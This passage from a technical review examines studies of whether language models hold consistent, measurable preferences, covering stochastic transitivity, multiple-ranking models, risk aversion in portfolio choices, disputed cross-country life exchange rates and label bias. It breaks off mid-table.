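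Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the ranking stays the same when the question is asked differently. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels, which rules out a ranking that depends on one particular prompt. This is again a weaker test of the order among closely ranked outcomes. If the outcomes in the five-group model were evenly spaced and the order within each group were reshuffled at random, the old and new utilities would still have a correlation of 0.96.

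They also looked for the ranking in the models' activations. They gave each model the text of one outcome at a time and trained a linear probe to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility from the activations. In larger models, the probe predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. The activations therefore contain information about an outcome's rank even when the model sees no other outcome to compare it with. But the probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the choices, such as how pleasant people would find the outcome. Predicting a choice also doesn't show that the model uses that information to make it.

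### Degrees of transitivity

When choices are probabilistic, transitivity comes in several strengths. Suppose x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at a rate no lower than the smaller of the other two rates. Strong stochastic transitivity requires a rate no lower than the larger.

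A Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong condition, as does any model that adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option's utility. The gap between x and z is the sum of the other two gaps, and with equal noise a larger gap always means a higher choice rate. This argument fails for the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues use, because it gives each outcome its own variance. Let x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Let x have a variance of 8.5, and y and z a variance of 0.5 each. Then

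$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(1/3)=0.63,\quad P(y\text{ over }z)=\Phi(1)=0.84,\quad P(x\text{ over }z)=\Phi(2/3)=0.75$$

Strong transitivity requires the last rate to be at least 0.84. It is lower because x is much noisier than y, even though x is the best of the three on average.

The Thurstonian model does satisfy the moderate condition. Write $d_{xy}$ for the difference in average utility between x and y, and $s_{xy}$ for the standard deviation of the noise in that comparison. Since $s_{xz}^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_z^2$ can't exceed $s_{xy}^2+s_{yz}^2$, $s_{xz}$ can't exceed $s_{xy}+s_{yz}$, and therefore

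$$\frac{d_{xz}}{s_{xz}}\ge\frac{d_{xy}+d_{yz}}{s_{xy}+s_{yz}}\ge\min\left(\frac{d_{xy}}{s_{xy}},\frac{d_{yz}}{s_{yz}}\right)$$

A cycle in majority choices therefore rules this model out. So does any triple in which x usually beats y and y usually beats z, but x beats z at a lower rate than either.

An agent might also have several rankings and draw one at random for each choice. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x", so in a mixture of rankings the three rates add up to at most 200 percent. With three options, the only constraint is that this limit holds in both directions around the cycle. The table shows how choices can meet some of the conditions and fail others.

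| x over y | y over z | x over z | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 88% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 63% | 84% | 75% | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 73% | 73% | 60% | no | no | yes | yes |
| 95% | 95% | 60% | no | no | yes | no |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | no | no | no | yes |
| 73% | 73% | 27% | no | no | no | no |

A researcher who finds "intransitive" choices could mean any row but the top one.

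### Several rankings instead of one

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the strong condition on seven open-weight models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which gave 1,225 pairs, and the models saw every pair in four wordings and both orders.

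For each triple, they measured how far the choice rate fell short of what strong transitivity requires. Some shortfall is inevitable in a finite sample, so for comparison they simulated data from a statistical model in which the choice rate depends only on the gap between two items' overall win rates and never falls as the gap grows. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of language model and task. They remained larger when the researchers repeated the test separately for each wording and order. The typical excess was between 1 and 9 percentage points, except for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, where it was 0.02 points.

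Chawla and colleagues' result counts against models with equal noise for every item, but it doesn't support their conclusion that no single utility, "however noisy", can explain these choices. One set of utilities with unequal noise can also violate strong transitivity, as the second row of the table shows. They also report one triple that neither kind of model can explain. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. This is a majority cycle, but it is one example from 19,600 triples.

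Option labels are another possible cause of the shortfalls. According to their algorithm, the researchers randomly drew a new pair of letters for each pair of items, and they didn't repeat the test with the letters held fixed. Suppose a model's logit gaps are 1 for x over y, 1 for y over z and 2 for x over z. If the letters drawn for x and z shift the logit gap by 1.5 in z's favour, the last gap shrinks to 0.5. The model then picks x over z only 62 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the other two pairs, even though the items' utilities haven't changed. Separating the data by wording and order wouldn't remove this problem.

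Their explanation is that a model contains several consistent rankings, learned from authors and annotators with different values. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, allowing for random lapses, and calculated an effective number of rankings that gives less weight to rare ones. For the car dilemmas, this number was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, which favored protecting children and pregnant women, and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, close to the maximum of five. For jokes, Gemma 4's effective number was 3.1, so whether a model has a single ranking can depend on the subject.

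To check for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues predicted choices on pairs they had left out of the fit. The mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and car dilemmas. They didn't compare it with the most obvious alternative, a Thurstonian model that has a separate variance for each item. The number of rankings also doesn't track the violations it is meant to explain. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B had the largest excess shortfall of any model listed, yet its fitted mixture had only one ranking.

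A mixture of rankings could describe the choice rates well without describing how the model chooses. When a model answers a fixed prompt directly, only the decoder's random draw varies between runs, so the network doesn't switch from one ranking to another. A model that reasons first might do something closer to switching, if different chains of thought appeal to different values. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave *as if* they had several rankings.

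Two of the four tasks are about facts rather than preferences. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city by population, third in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in the dominant one. Denver's population rank has one correct answer, so this disagreement shows confusion about a fact. Because inconsistent rankings also appear in factual tasks, finding them in moral tasks isn't enough to show that a model has conflicting values.

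### Improving an option by degrees

Someone who prefers a modest pay rise to a new kayak should also prefer a large pay rise to the kayak. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a test on this idea in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each, varying a single feature. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each set of seven versions was in a clear order, and 100 of 146 sets passed.

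The researchers compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 outside statements, using 20 trials per comparison at temperature 0. This gave 3,000 curves per model. Each curve shows how often the model chose a ladder's seven steps, taken one at a time, over one outside statement. A curve passed if the rate never fell from one step to the next. On average, 59.5 percent of curves passed across 16 model configurations. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time, so they seldom misunderstood which step was better.

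This pass rate understates how orderly the curves are, because a dip at any of six steps makes a curve fail. If dips were independent and equally likely at each step, a chance of about 8 percent per step would produce this rate. A curve with its points in random order, without ties, would pass only once in 5,040 times. Most curves also had a clear trend, and a smooth non-decreasing or non-increasing curve accounted for 93 percent of the variation on average.

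A dip implies a cycle only if the rate drops from above one half to below it. If a model chooses the fourth version over the kayak 80 percent of the time and the fifth version 70 percent of the time, it violates strong transitivity, but its majority choices still fit one ranking because it prefers both versions to the kayak. At temperature 0, however, a tiny change in the logits near a tie can flip all ten answers in one order, so the size of a dip is a poor measure of the size of the underlying change. By contrast, Ajayi and colleagues read the probabilities of the pretrained model GLM-4.5 Base directly, which makes even minute dips visible. Only 10.1 percent of its curves passed, even though its curves were among the closest of all to a smooth trend.

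The table gives the percentage of curves that passed for the six models tested with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised every model's score, and size didn't predict the score. Mini scored higher than the full model both with and without reasoning, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full model without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale, and suggest that training small models on the outputs of large ones may make the small models more coherent. The evidence that reasoning improves coherence is weaker outside this family. Reasoning added only a few points for Nemotron and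 Opus, and it lowered GLM's score by almost nine points.

Some of the gain may also come from flat curves, which count as passing. A model that always picks the outside statement, however good the ladder's version becomes, has a flat curve at zero. Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning on, but its average curve was notably flat, and only 58 percent of its curves showed a statistically significant trend. Reasoning also reduced the share of significant trends in all three GPT-5.4 models, from 86 to 77 percent in Nano's case. Reasoning may make choices more orderly, or it may make models pick the same side of a comparison throughout. Counting only the curves that cross from one side to the other would help distinguish these explanations.

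### Seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rank violations of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each violation was a one-sentence scene, such as a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel. Five models, all with reasoning turned off, chose which of two scenes was morally worse, and the researchers read the probabilities of the labels "1" and "2" directly. Six sets of scenes, two orders and five models gave 60 choice sets of 21 pairs each.

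They defined a single ranking in two ways. The looser definition requires the model's choices on every pair to agree with the ranking at least half the time, which amounts to weak stochastic transitivity, and 36 of the 60 sets met it. The stricter one requires agreement at least nine times out of ten, and only 8 sets met it, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 met the looser definition in 9 of its 12 sets and the stricter one in none.

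Wasson and colleagues describe this structure as partial and unstable. It is also far more than chance would produce. With seven options, only 0.24 percent of possible choice patterns are transitive, so coin flips would pass the looser test in about 0.14 of 60 sets on average, compared with the observed 36. The stricter test measures decisiveness as well as order, and someone who finds two wrongs almost equally bad has no reason to pick one of them 90 percent of the time.

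Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, which counts against the explanation that Chawla and colleagues favour. The fourth row of the earlier table suggests why this test can be harder to pass than the looser one. If a model picks x over y 95 percent of the time and y over z 95 percent of the time, any mixture of rankings must put x over z at least 90 percent of the time. A model that is this decisive on the first two pairs but close to evenly split between x and z therefore fails. The two studies also used different models and items, and Chawla and colleagues accepted an approximate fit.

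Reversing the order of the two scenes changed the ranking, or how the choices violated it, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked running over the squirrel as the worst of the seven acts, but second from last when the order was reversed.

A fixed bias towards one position can make a model's choices form a cycle even when its utilities are stable. Suppose z is better than y by 0.8 logits, y is better than x by 0.8, and the scene listed first gets a bonus of 1. The prompts list x before y, y before z, and x before z. The model picks x over y and y over z 55 percent of the time each, because the bonus slightly outweighs the difference in utility. But it picks z over x 65 percent of the time, because the difference between them is 1.6 logits, which is larger than the bonus, so its most frequent choices form a cycle. If each pair is listed in the reverse order, the bonus adds to every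 difference and the model ranks the scenes correctly as z, y, x.

Wasson and colleagues tested each order of the options separately, so some of their violations may come from position alone. The same is true of the tests that Chawla and colleagues ran within a single order, but not of their pooled test, which averages the two orders. If one position gets a constant bonus, that average still rises with the true gap between the options, so the bonus can't by itself violate strong transitivity.

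### Averages and standards

Averaging can also create an order that wasn't in the individual choice sets. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a single ranking, with physical care violations as the worst and loyalty violations as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of their individual sets, and the researchers call it an artifact.

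Averaging can also produce a cycle from sets of choices that each fit a ranking. In their example, one set has rates of 90, 60 and 90 percent for x over y, y over z and x over z, and another has rates of 20, 90 and 0 percent. The averages are 55, 75 and 45 percent, so x is preferred to y, y to z, and z to x.

Averaging over scenes is reasonable for describing how a model ranks cruelty to animals against disloyalty in general, because no single scene can show that, but the average may be misleading about what the model will choose in a particular case. An exact match across seven positions is also a demanding standard, because swapping two adjacent items counts as a different ranking.

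The verdict depends even more on whether researchers count failures by triple or by choice set. A set of seven options contains 35 triples. If 1 percent of triples were cycles and they occurred independently, 30 percent of such sets would contain at least one. A cycle rate of about 1.5 percent would produce the 40 percent failure rate in the moral test. This estimate is rough, and the true rate is probably higher, because one reversed choice often creates several cycles. Still, the same model could have cycles in fewer than 1 percent of triples and no consistent ranking in a third of choice sets. With 500 outcomes, a 1 percent cycle rate means about 207,000 cycles.

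The studies disagree about scale partly because they tested different ranges of models. *Utility Engineering* compared models from half a billion to 405 billion parameters and measured scale by MMLU score, while the clearest evidence against its finding comes from three sizes of GPT-5.4. Models' choices could become much more orderly between very weak and moderately strong models and then stop improving. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the only model that both studies tested. It passed on 60.0 percent of the ladder curves without reasoning, while the far more capable GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3 percent. Testing the other models from *Utility Engineering* on the same ladders would show whether the earlier trend holds for small differences between options as well as large ones.

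## Do the sizes of the elicited utilities mean anything?

A ranking doesn't determine the sizes of the gaps between options. To show that the sizes mean something, we need a test that the wrong gaps would fail, and lotteries provide one. In the earlier example, z, y and x had scores of 0, 1 and 2, so an even lottery between z and x was worth 1, the same as y. If we cube the scores to 0, 1 and 8, the ranking stays the same, but the lottery is now worth 4 and y is still worth 1. A model that is indifferent between the lottery and y fits the original scores but not the cubed ones.

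### Do the scores predict choices between lotteries?

Mazeika and colleagues compared each lottery's fitted score with the average score of its prizes and found that the typical difference was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores. This is the right kind of evidence for cardinal utility because the fitting procedure doesn't require the two numbers to agree.

However, the size of the error is hard to judge without a baseline. Suppose $0 has a utility of 0.1 and $100 has a utility of 0.3, so an even lottery between them should have a utility of 0.2. A model that ranks the lottery anywhere between its two prizes will be within 0.1 of that value, even if the probabilities don't affect its ranking. That error looks tiny because the fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3. A better measure would divide the error by the gap between the prizes' utilities.

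The same test covered lotteries with unstated probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is to win. The error again fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.68. But this result depends on the probabilities used in the average. If the candidates' utilities range from 0 to 1, any utility in that range for a Democratic win would be correct under some set of probabilities.

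A third test has a better baseline. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. Suppose the good ending is worth 1 and the bad ending 0. If the good ending follows the first start 70 percent of the time and the second start 20 percent of the time, the starts should be worth 0.7 and 0.2. The utilities of more capable models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as ones in which hard work makes a promotion less likely, so the good fit wasn't automatic.

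### Testing the axioms directly

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the four axioms behind von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Some tasks stated a clear goal and others left it open. They scored each model by the share of its decisions that satisfied the axioms, and models that reasoned before answering scored consistently higher than models that didn't. A model could score high overall and still violate independence, the axiom that lets us calculate a lottery's utility by averaging over its outcomes. The gambles they gave to one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, are more informative about the size of its utilities.

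In these gambles, the model chose between a sure payment and a chance of a larger one, such as $5 for certain or a 10 percent chance of $100. Qwen3-4B switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure payment. Tak and colleagues fitted a utility function $x^\rho$ to its choices and found $\rho$ close to 1, so each extra dollar adds about the same utility. A second curve, for how much weight the model gives each probability, was also close to a straight line.

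Qwen3-4B takes the better gamble almost every time, whether the advantage is large or small, so its choice rates reveal little about how much better one option is. Its switching points are more informative because they show which sure payment is worth as much as each gamble. A model can therefore have a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale for money that its log-odds gaps don't measure.

The switching points can't establish both that utility is linear in money and that the model takes probabilities at face value, though. Suppose the model is indifferent between a sure payment $S$ and a probability $p$ of winning $G$ whenever $S=pG$. This fits a utility equal to the payment, with probabilities taken at face value. It also fits a utility equal to the square of the payment, with every probability squared, because $S^2=p^2G^2$ gives the same switching point. The switching points do show that the model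 follows average payoffs, but it may simply be applying a textbook formula, which provides no way to compare a kayak with an election result.

Another test by Tak and colleagues fits expected utility less well. They offered the model a choice between a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning and a bet with unknown odds, and it strongly preferred the known chance. An expected-utility maximiser would do this only if it believed the unknown odds were worse than even, and they had worded the prompt to give no hint of that.

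### Adding a worse portfolio

Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment tests size differently, by checking whether an irrelevant option changes the gap between two others. The portfolios have expected returns of 2 to 18 percent and standard deviations of 10 to 55 percent. One portfolio dominates another if it has a higher return and lower risk.

All twelve models favoured the dominating portfolio in every such pair, after correction for position. Transitivity was also high. When x beat y and y beat z, x beat z in 85.7 percent of cases for Claude 4.5 Haiku and in 100 percent for four other models. Guessing on the third comparison would give 50 percent. But both tests depend only on which option is ahead, so a model could pass them however large or small the gaps between options.

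For this test of independence of irrelevant alternatives, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that both of the original ones dominated. They turned the change in the log-odds gap between the original two, $D$, into an index:

$$I=\frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}$$

The index is 1 if the gap doesn't change. If the gap grows from 1 to 2, so that a 73/27 split becomes 88/12, the index is 0.54. The average index ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. Buchanan and Foster call this the weakest of their six tests for the group as a whole.

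These scores don't measure how much each model's utilities changed, because $D$ is in log-odds. In the paper's notation, $D$ is the change in utility multiplied by the scale $\kappa$ and divided by the temperature. A model with large logit gaps will therefore score lower than a model with small gaps, even if the third portfolio changes their utilities equally. Decoding Gemma 4 at a temperature of about 17 would raise its index to roughly Llama's level without changing its logits.

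Dividing by the scale corrects for this. The table converts each average index back to a typical change in log-odds, then divides by $\kappa$. In Buchanan and Foster's formula, one unit of utility is one percentage point of expected return, so the last column is in percentage points. The typical changes are slight underestimates, because averaging the index gives less weight to large changes.

| Model | Scale κ | Index | Typical change in log-odds | Change divided by κ |
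|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.322 | 1.65 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.644 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.327 | 1.63 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.2 |

Except for Gemma 2, the index rises steadily as the scale falls. The largest change in log-odds is 17 times the smallest, but less than 4 times the smallest after dividing each change by the model's scale. This division also moves Gemma 4 from worst to best and Llama 3.1 8B from best to second worst. With two other wordings of the prompt, Gemma 4 again ranks first. Llama 3.1 8B ranks last, with changes of about 10 and 11 percentage points.

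The remaining violations are large. Adding a portfolio that nobody should choose shifts the comparison between the other two by as much as 2 to 7 points of expected return, on a 16-point range. Buchanan and Foster argue that the order of the options is fairly stable and that the instability affects choices only near indifference. With shifts this large, many ordinary pairs count as near indifference.

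The other five models, whose logits are hidden, don't follow the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has both the largest scale among them (1.04) and the highest index (0.80). Their scales are estimated from sampled choices, and anything the utility formula misses tends to make these estimates too small. For four of the five, the indexes also come from counts of answers, so sampling error can look like a change in the odds. It therefore isn't safe to compare these models' scales or indexes with those in the table.

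### Does the unit stay the same?

Dividing by $\kappa$ assumes that a model has one scale for all prompts, but Buchanan and Foster's robustness checks suggest that the scale depends on which portfolios are compared. They had chosen pairs of portfolios that would give the most precise estimates, which favours pairs with large differences. When they drew pairs at random instead, the estimated scale rose by 7 to 47 percent, depending on the model. One possible reason is that logit gaps level off when portfolios differ a lot, so each extra unit of utility adds less to the gap.

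The formula also explained less of the variation in the logits, 48 to 71 percent compared with 89 to 98 percent before. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since pairs with smaller differences leave less variation to explain. But risk aversion $\beta$ changed by no more than 12 percent in any model, because the unit cancels out of it. The estimates of how a model trades risk against return are therefore more reliable than the estimates of how many logits correspond to one unit of utility.

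A changing unit could also explain part of the third portfolio's effect. If adding the portfolio shrank every gap by a fifth, the odds would change but the relative sizes of the gaps wouldn't. One could test whether each gap changes in proportion to its original size. Either way, researchers couldn't compare gaps from menus of different lengths.

### Training a model to have a utility function

Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its logits would follow a chosen utility function. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the utility difference under a target level of risk aversion, $\beta$, and trained the model until its logit gap matched that difference times a fixed scale. On new pairs, the model's estimated $\beta$ was 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045, and 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk.

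The paper states that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but its standard errors (0.000017 and 0.000003) put the targets about 3.5 and 4 standard errors from the estimates. These differences are too small to matter in practice. The formula explained 99.4 and 99.9 percent of the variation in the two models' logits, so the method recovers a utility function when the logits contain one. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces such logits.

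A third portfolio still had an effect even when the models got the pairs right. An earlier training objective that concentrated on the gaps within pairs produced models that fitted their target utilities almost perfectly but had indexes of only 0.587 and 0.355. The changes, divided by their scales, were 1.3 and 2.1 percentage points. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for letting a dominated option change the odds, which reduced the changes to about 0.6 and 0.1 points.

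To check the index directly, they also trained three otherwise identical models with scales of 1, 2 and 4. As the scale increased, the index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496. If the third portfolio had changed utilities by the same amount in all three models, the larger scale alone would have lowered the index to about 0.80. So scale accounts for about a third of the drop, and the rest reflects larger changes in the utilities.

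### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The best-known claim about the size of models' utilities comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who report that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. They asked the model to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people from different countries are saved from terminal illness, and they fitted a utility to each outcome. For each country $X$, they then fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ people:

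$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

The slope $a_X$ shows how much the number of people matters, and $b_X$ is the utility of saving one person. If two countries have the same slope $a$, saving $N_1$ people in the first is as good as saving $N_2$ in the second when

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2}=\exp\left(\frac{b_2-b_1}{a}\right)$$

An exchange rate of 10 to 1 means the difference between the countries is 2.3 times the slope. This could be because the country matters a great deal or because the number of people matters very little. Suppose the model's log-odds favour Japan by 0.46 when the numbers are equal, and a tenfold increase in the number of people also adds 0.46. The exchange rate is then 10 to 1, even though the model picks one Japanese patient over one American only 61 percent of the time. Halving the country effect would reduce the rate to about 3 to 1.

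An exchange rate marks a point of indifference, and stretching the utility scale wouldn't move that point, so the rate doesn't require cardinal utilities. A researcher could find it directly by varying the number of American patients until the model chose each side equally often. The published rates come from fitted curves, so they also depend on whether the curves are right. Mazeika and colleagues found that logarithmic curves usually fitted very well, and excluded cases where the fit was poor.

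If the utility curves for two countries have different slopes, the exchange rate between them depends on how many people are saved. With utilities of $\ln N$ and $2\ln N$, saving 10 people in the second country has the same utility as saving 100 in the first, and saving 100 in the second has the same utility as saving 10,000 in the first. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get a single figure for each pair of countries.

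On the logarithmic curve, the utility of saving 10 people is halfway between the utilities of saving 1 and 100. A model with this utility function should therefore also be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and an even chance of saving 1 or 100, even though the lottery saves 50.5 people on average. If the model clearly preferred the lottery, the logarithmic curve might still describe its pairwise choices, but it wouldn't be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

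### The dispute over the exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues give the model two "observations about the state of the world" and ask which implied state it would prefer. They don't tell it that saving one group means letting the other die. In an online discussion of the paper, critics pointed out that a model could take this as a question about which piece of news is better. News that an American has been cured of malaria, for example, also implies that there is malaria in America, so someone could prefer to hear that a Nigerian has been cured without valuing Nigerian lives more.

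One critic reran the experiments with the released code and a more explicit prompt. Each option stated what would happen to both groups. For example, in one option 600 Christians were saved and 500 Muslims died, and in the other the 500 Muslims were saved and the 600 Christians died. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions, although the exchange rates didn't fall all the way to 1. The change in wording should have made no difference if the original question was already about a trade-off.

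The paper's first author replied that the team had meant each option to be read as news and judged against an assumed baseline. He said that an explicit trade-off describes different states of the world, so he wouldn't expect exactly the same utilities. He also argued that terminal illness exists everywhere, so news of a cure reveals little else about a country. He added that the sizes of the utilities had been quite robust when the team specified that the patients "would otherwise die".

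This supports the experiment better than it supports the headline. The claim that a model would give up ten lives for one is about a trade-off, and the rates shrank when the prompt spelled out that trade-off. The author also maintained that the original prompt already implied that only one group could be saved, but if so, it's hard to see why stating this would change the results so much.

He agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. He also said, without giving figures, that letting them reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, and he compared the two sets of results to people's fast and slow judgements. If this is right, the 10-to-1 rate describes GPT-4o's immediate answers to one kind of question and would be a poor guide to what the model would recommend after thinking about a real decision.

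The claim that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American has a similar weakness. In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, the same critic found that a year of healthy life was worth much more when the recipient was "you" than when the prompt added that "you" meant an AI assistant. It was worth even less when the prompt mentioned only an AI assistant. At least part of the apparent selfishness may therefore come from the model interpreting "you" as a person.

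### Which sizes survive a change of wording?

The strong correlations that Mazeika and colleagues found when they varied the wording don't settle the dispute, because exchange rates can change a lot even when the utilities are strongly correlated. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and a new wording moves each one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between the old and new utilities is still 0.98. But if the slope for number of lives is 0.1, moving one country by 0.2 relative to another multiplies their exchange rate by $e^2$, or 7.4.

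Buchanan and Foster repeated the portfolio experiment with a compact, table-like prompt and with a prompt that changed some of the wording, such as "choose" to "select". They also let four of the models explain their reasoning before answering. The table shows Buchanan and Foster's estimates of risk aversion, multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Original | Compact | Reworded | Original with reasoning |
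|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | – |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 | – |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

All the estimates are positive, so the finding that these models are risk-averse holds for all three wordings, though only barely for Llama 3.1 8B with the compact prompt. The comparison between models is less robust. The most risk-averse model is different for each wording, and Ministral's estimate changes by a factor of 2.6, not much less than the 3.7-fold range between models in the original wording. But the estimates for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B each vary by less than a fifth.

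Llama 3.1 8B's estimates vary so much partly because its logits hardly respond to the portfolios. When one portfolio has a return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20, and the other has a return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 35, the fitted formula gives the riskier one a 46 percent chance of being chosen under the original prompt and 52 percent under the compact one. Because $\beta$ is the ratio of two very small slopes, this small change in behaviour shifts the estimate from strong risk aversion to almost none.

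The scale is no more stable than risk aversion. It fell by almost half for Llama 3.1 8B under the compact prompt, and by 40 percent for Qwen 3 8B under the reworded one. Reasoning raised it in all four models tested, by almost a factor of five for Llama. A log-odds gap of 1 therefore corresponds to a different gap in utility in each version of the experiment, even for the same model.

Instructions that do more than reword the question can change the whole utility curve. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with fear made it gradually more cautious. Both methods bent the fitted utility curve so that each extra dollar added less utility than the one before, but the model's score on the rationality axioms fell only modestly. A model can thus make fairly coherent choices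 under each prompt even though the sizes of its utilities depend on the prompt.

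## Does an even or order-dependent split show indifference?

Standard gambles, certainty equivalents and exchange rates all depend on finding the point where a model is indifferent. Researchers usually treat this point as reached when the model gives x and y about 50 percent each, or when it picks the same label in both orders, so that averaging the orders produces an even split. A utility fit then gives x and y the same utility.

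Suppose the options are a car and $3,000. The model may be indifferent, ranking them as equally good. It may have a preferential gap, so that neither is better but they aren't equally good. It may contain conflicting rankings, some favouring the car and some the money. Or its answers may not depend on what the options are, in which case they would split the same way if we replaced the car with a pencil.

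### Is "A" a code for indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue for the first explanation. When the models they tested had no confident preference, they often chose the same label regardless of the order of the options. GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking one label as a strategy that models have learned for expressing indifference when a prompt forces them to choose.

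The paper's statistical evidence is that fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better when the fit averages both orders, so that answering "A" both times counts as a 50/50 split. But averaging would improve prediction whatever caused the order effect, because any influence of position that is unrelated to the options makes choices harder to predict from utilities, and averaging removes much of it.

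Their example with the car is more informative. GPT-4o consistently chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car, but when the sum was $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. So its answers did depend on what the options were, and the order-dependent ones came at a sum between two where its preference was clear.

A fixed bonus for the label "A" would produce the same answers without any special strategy. Suppose the bonus is 2 logits, and the model's preference for a sum of $M$ dollars over the car is $2\ln(M/3000)$ logits. Then "A" is the most probable answer in both orders for any sum between about $1,100 and $8,150. At $5,000 the model prefers the money by 1.02 logits, a 74/26 split after correcting for position, but it still picks "A" both times. If there is such a bonus, an order-dependent answer shows only that the preference is smaller than the bonus. A preferential gap would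 also fit the three answers, since $10,000 could be clearly better than the car even if $3,000 isn't comparable with it.

### Two copies of the same portfolio

We can partly separate these explanations by offering a model two identical options. Whatever the model's preferences, an option can't be better than itself or incomparable with itself, so a model that engages with the options should be indifferent between them.

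Buchanan and Foster used such pairs to measure label bias. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is an even split and 0 means that one label gets all the probability. The less favoured label's share is half the score, so a score of 0.836 is about a 58/42 split. Three of the twelve models (Gemma 4 31B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) scored 0.000, and GPT-4o scored 0.009. These models' answers do depend on what the options contain, because they favour the better portfolio whenever one dominates the other. Many models therefore pick one label when they have nothing to choose between, as Mazeika and colleagues' account predicts.

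The account also predicts that the lean towards a label is strong when the options tie and weak when they don't, whereas a fixed bonus would be the same in both cases. The table compares the two cases for the open-weight models. Its third column converts the score into a typical logit gap between the labels. The last column gives the average bonus for "A" on random pairs of different portfolios, where negative values mean a bonus for "B".

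| Model | Score on identical portfolios | Implied logit gap | Average bonus for "A" on different portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
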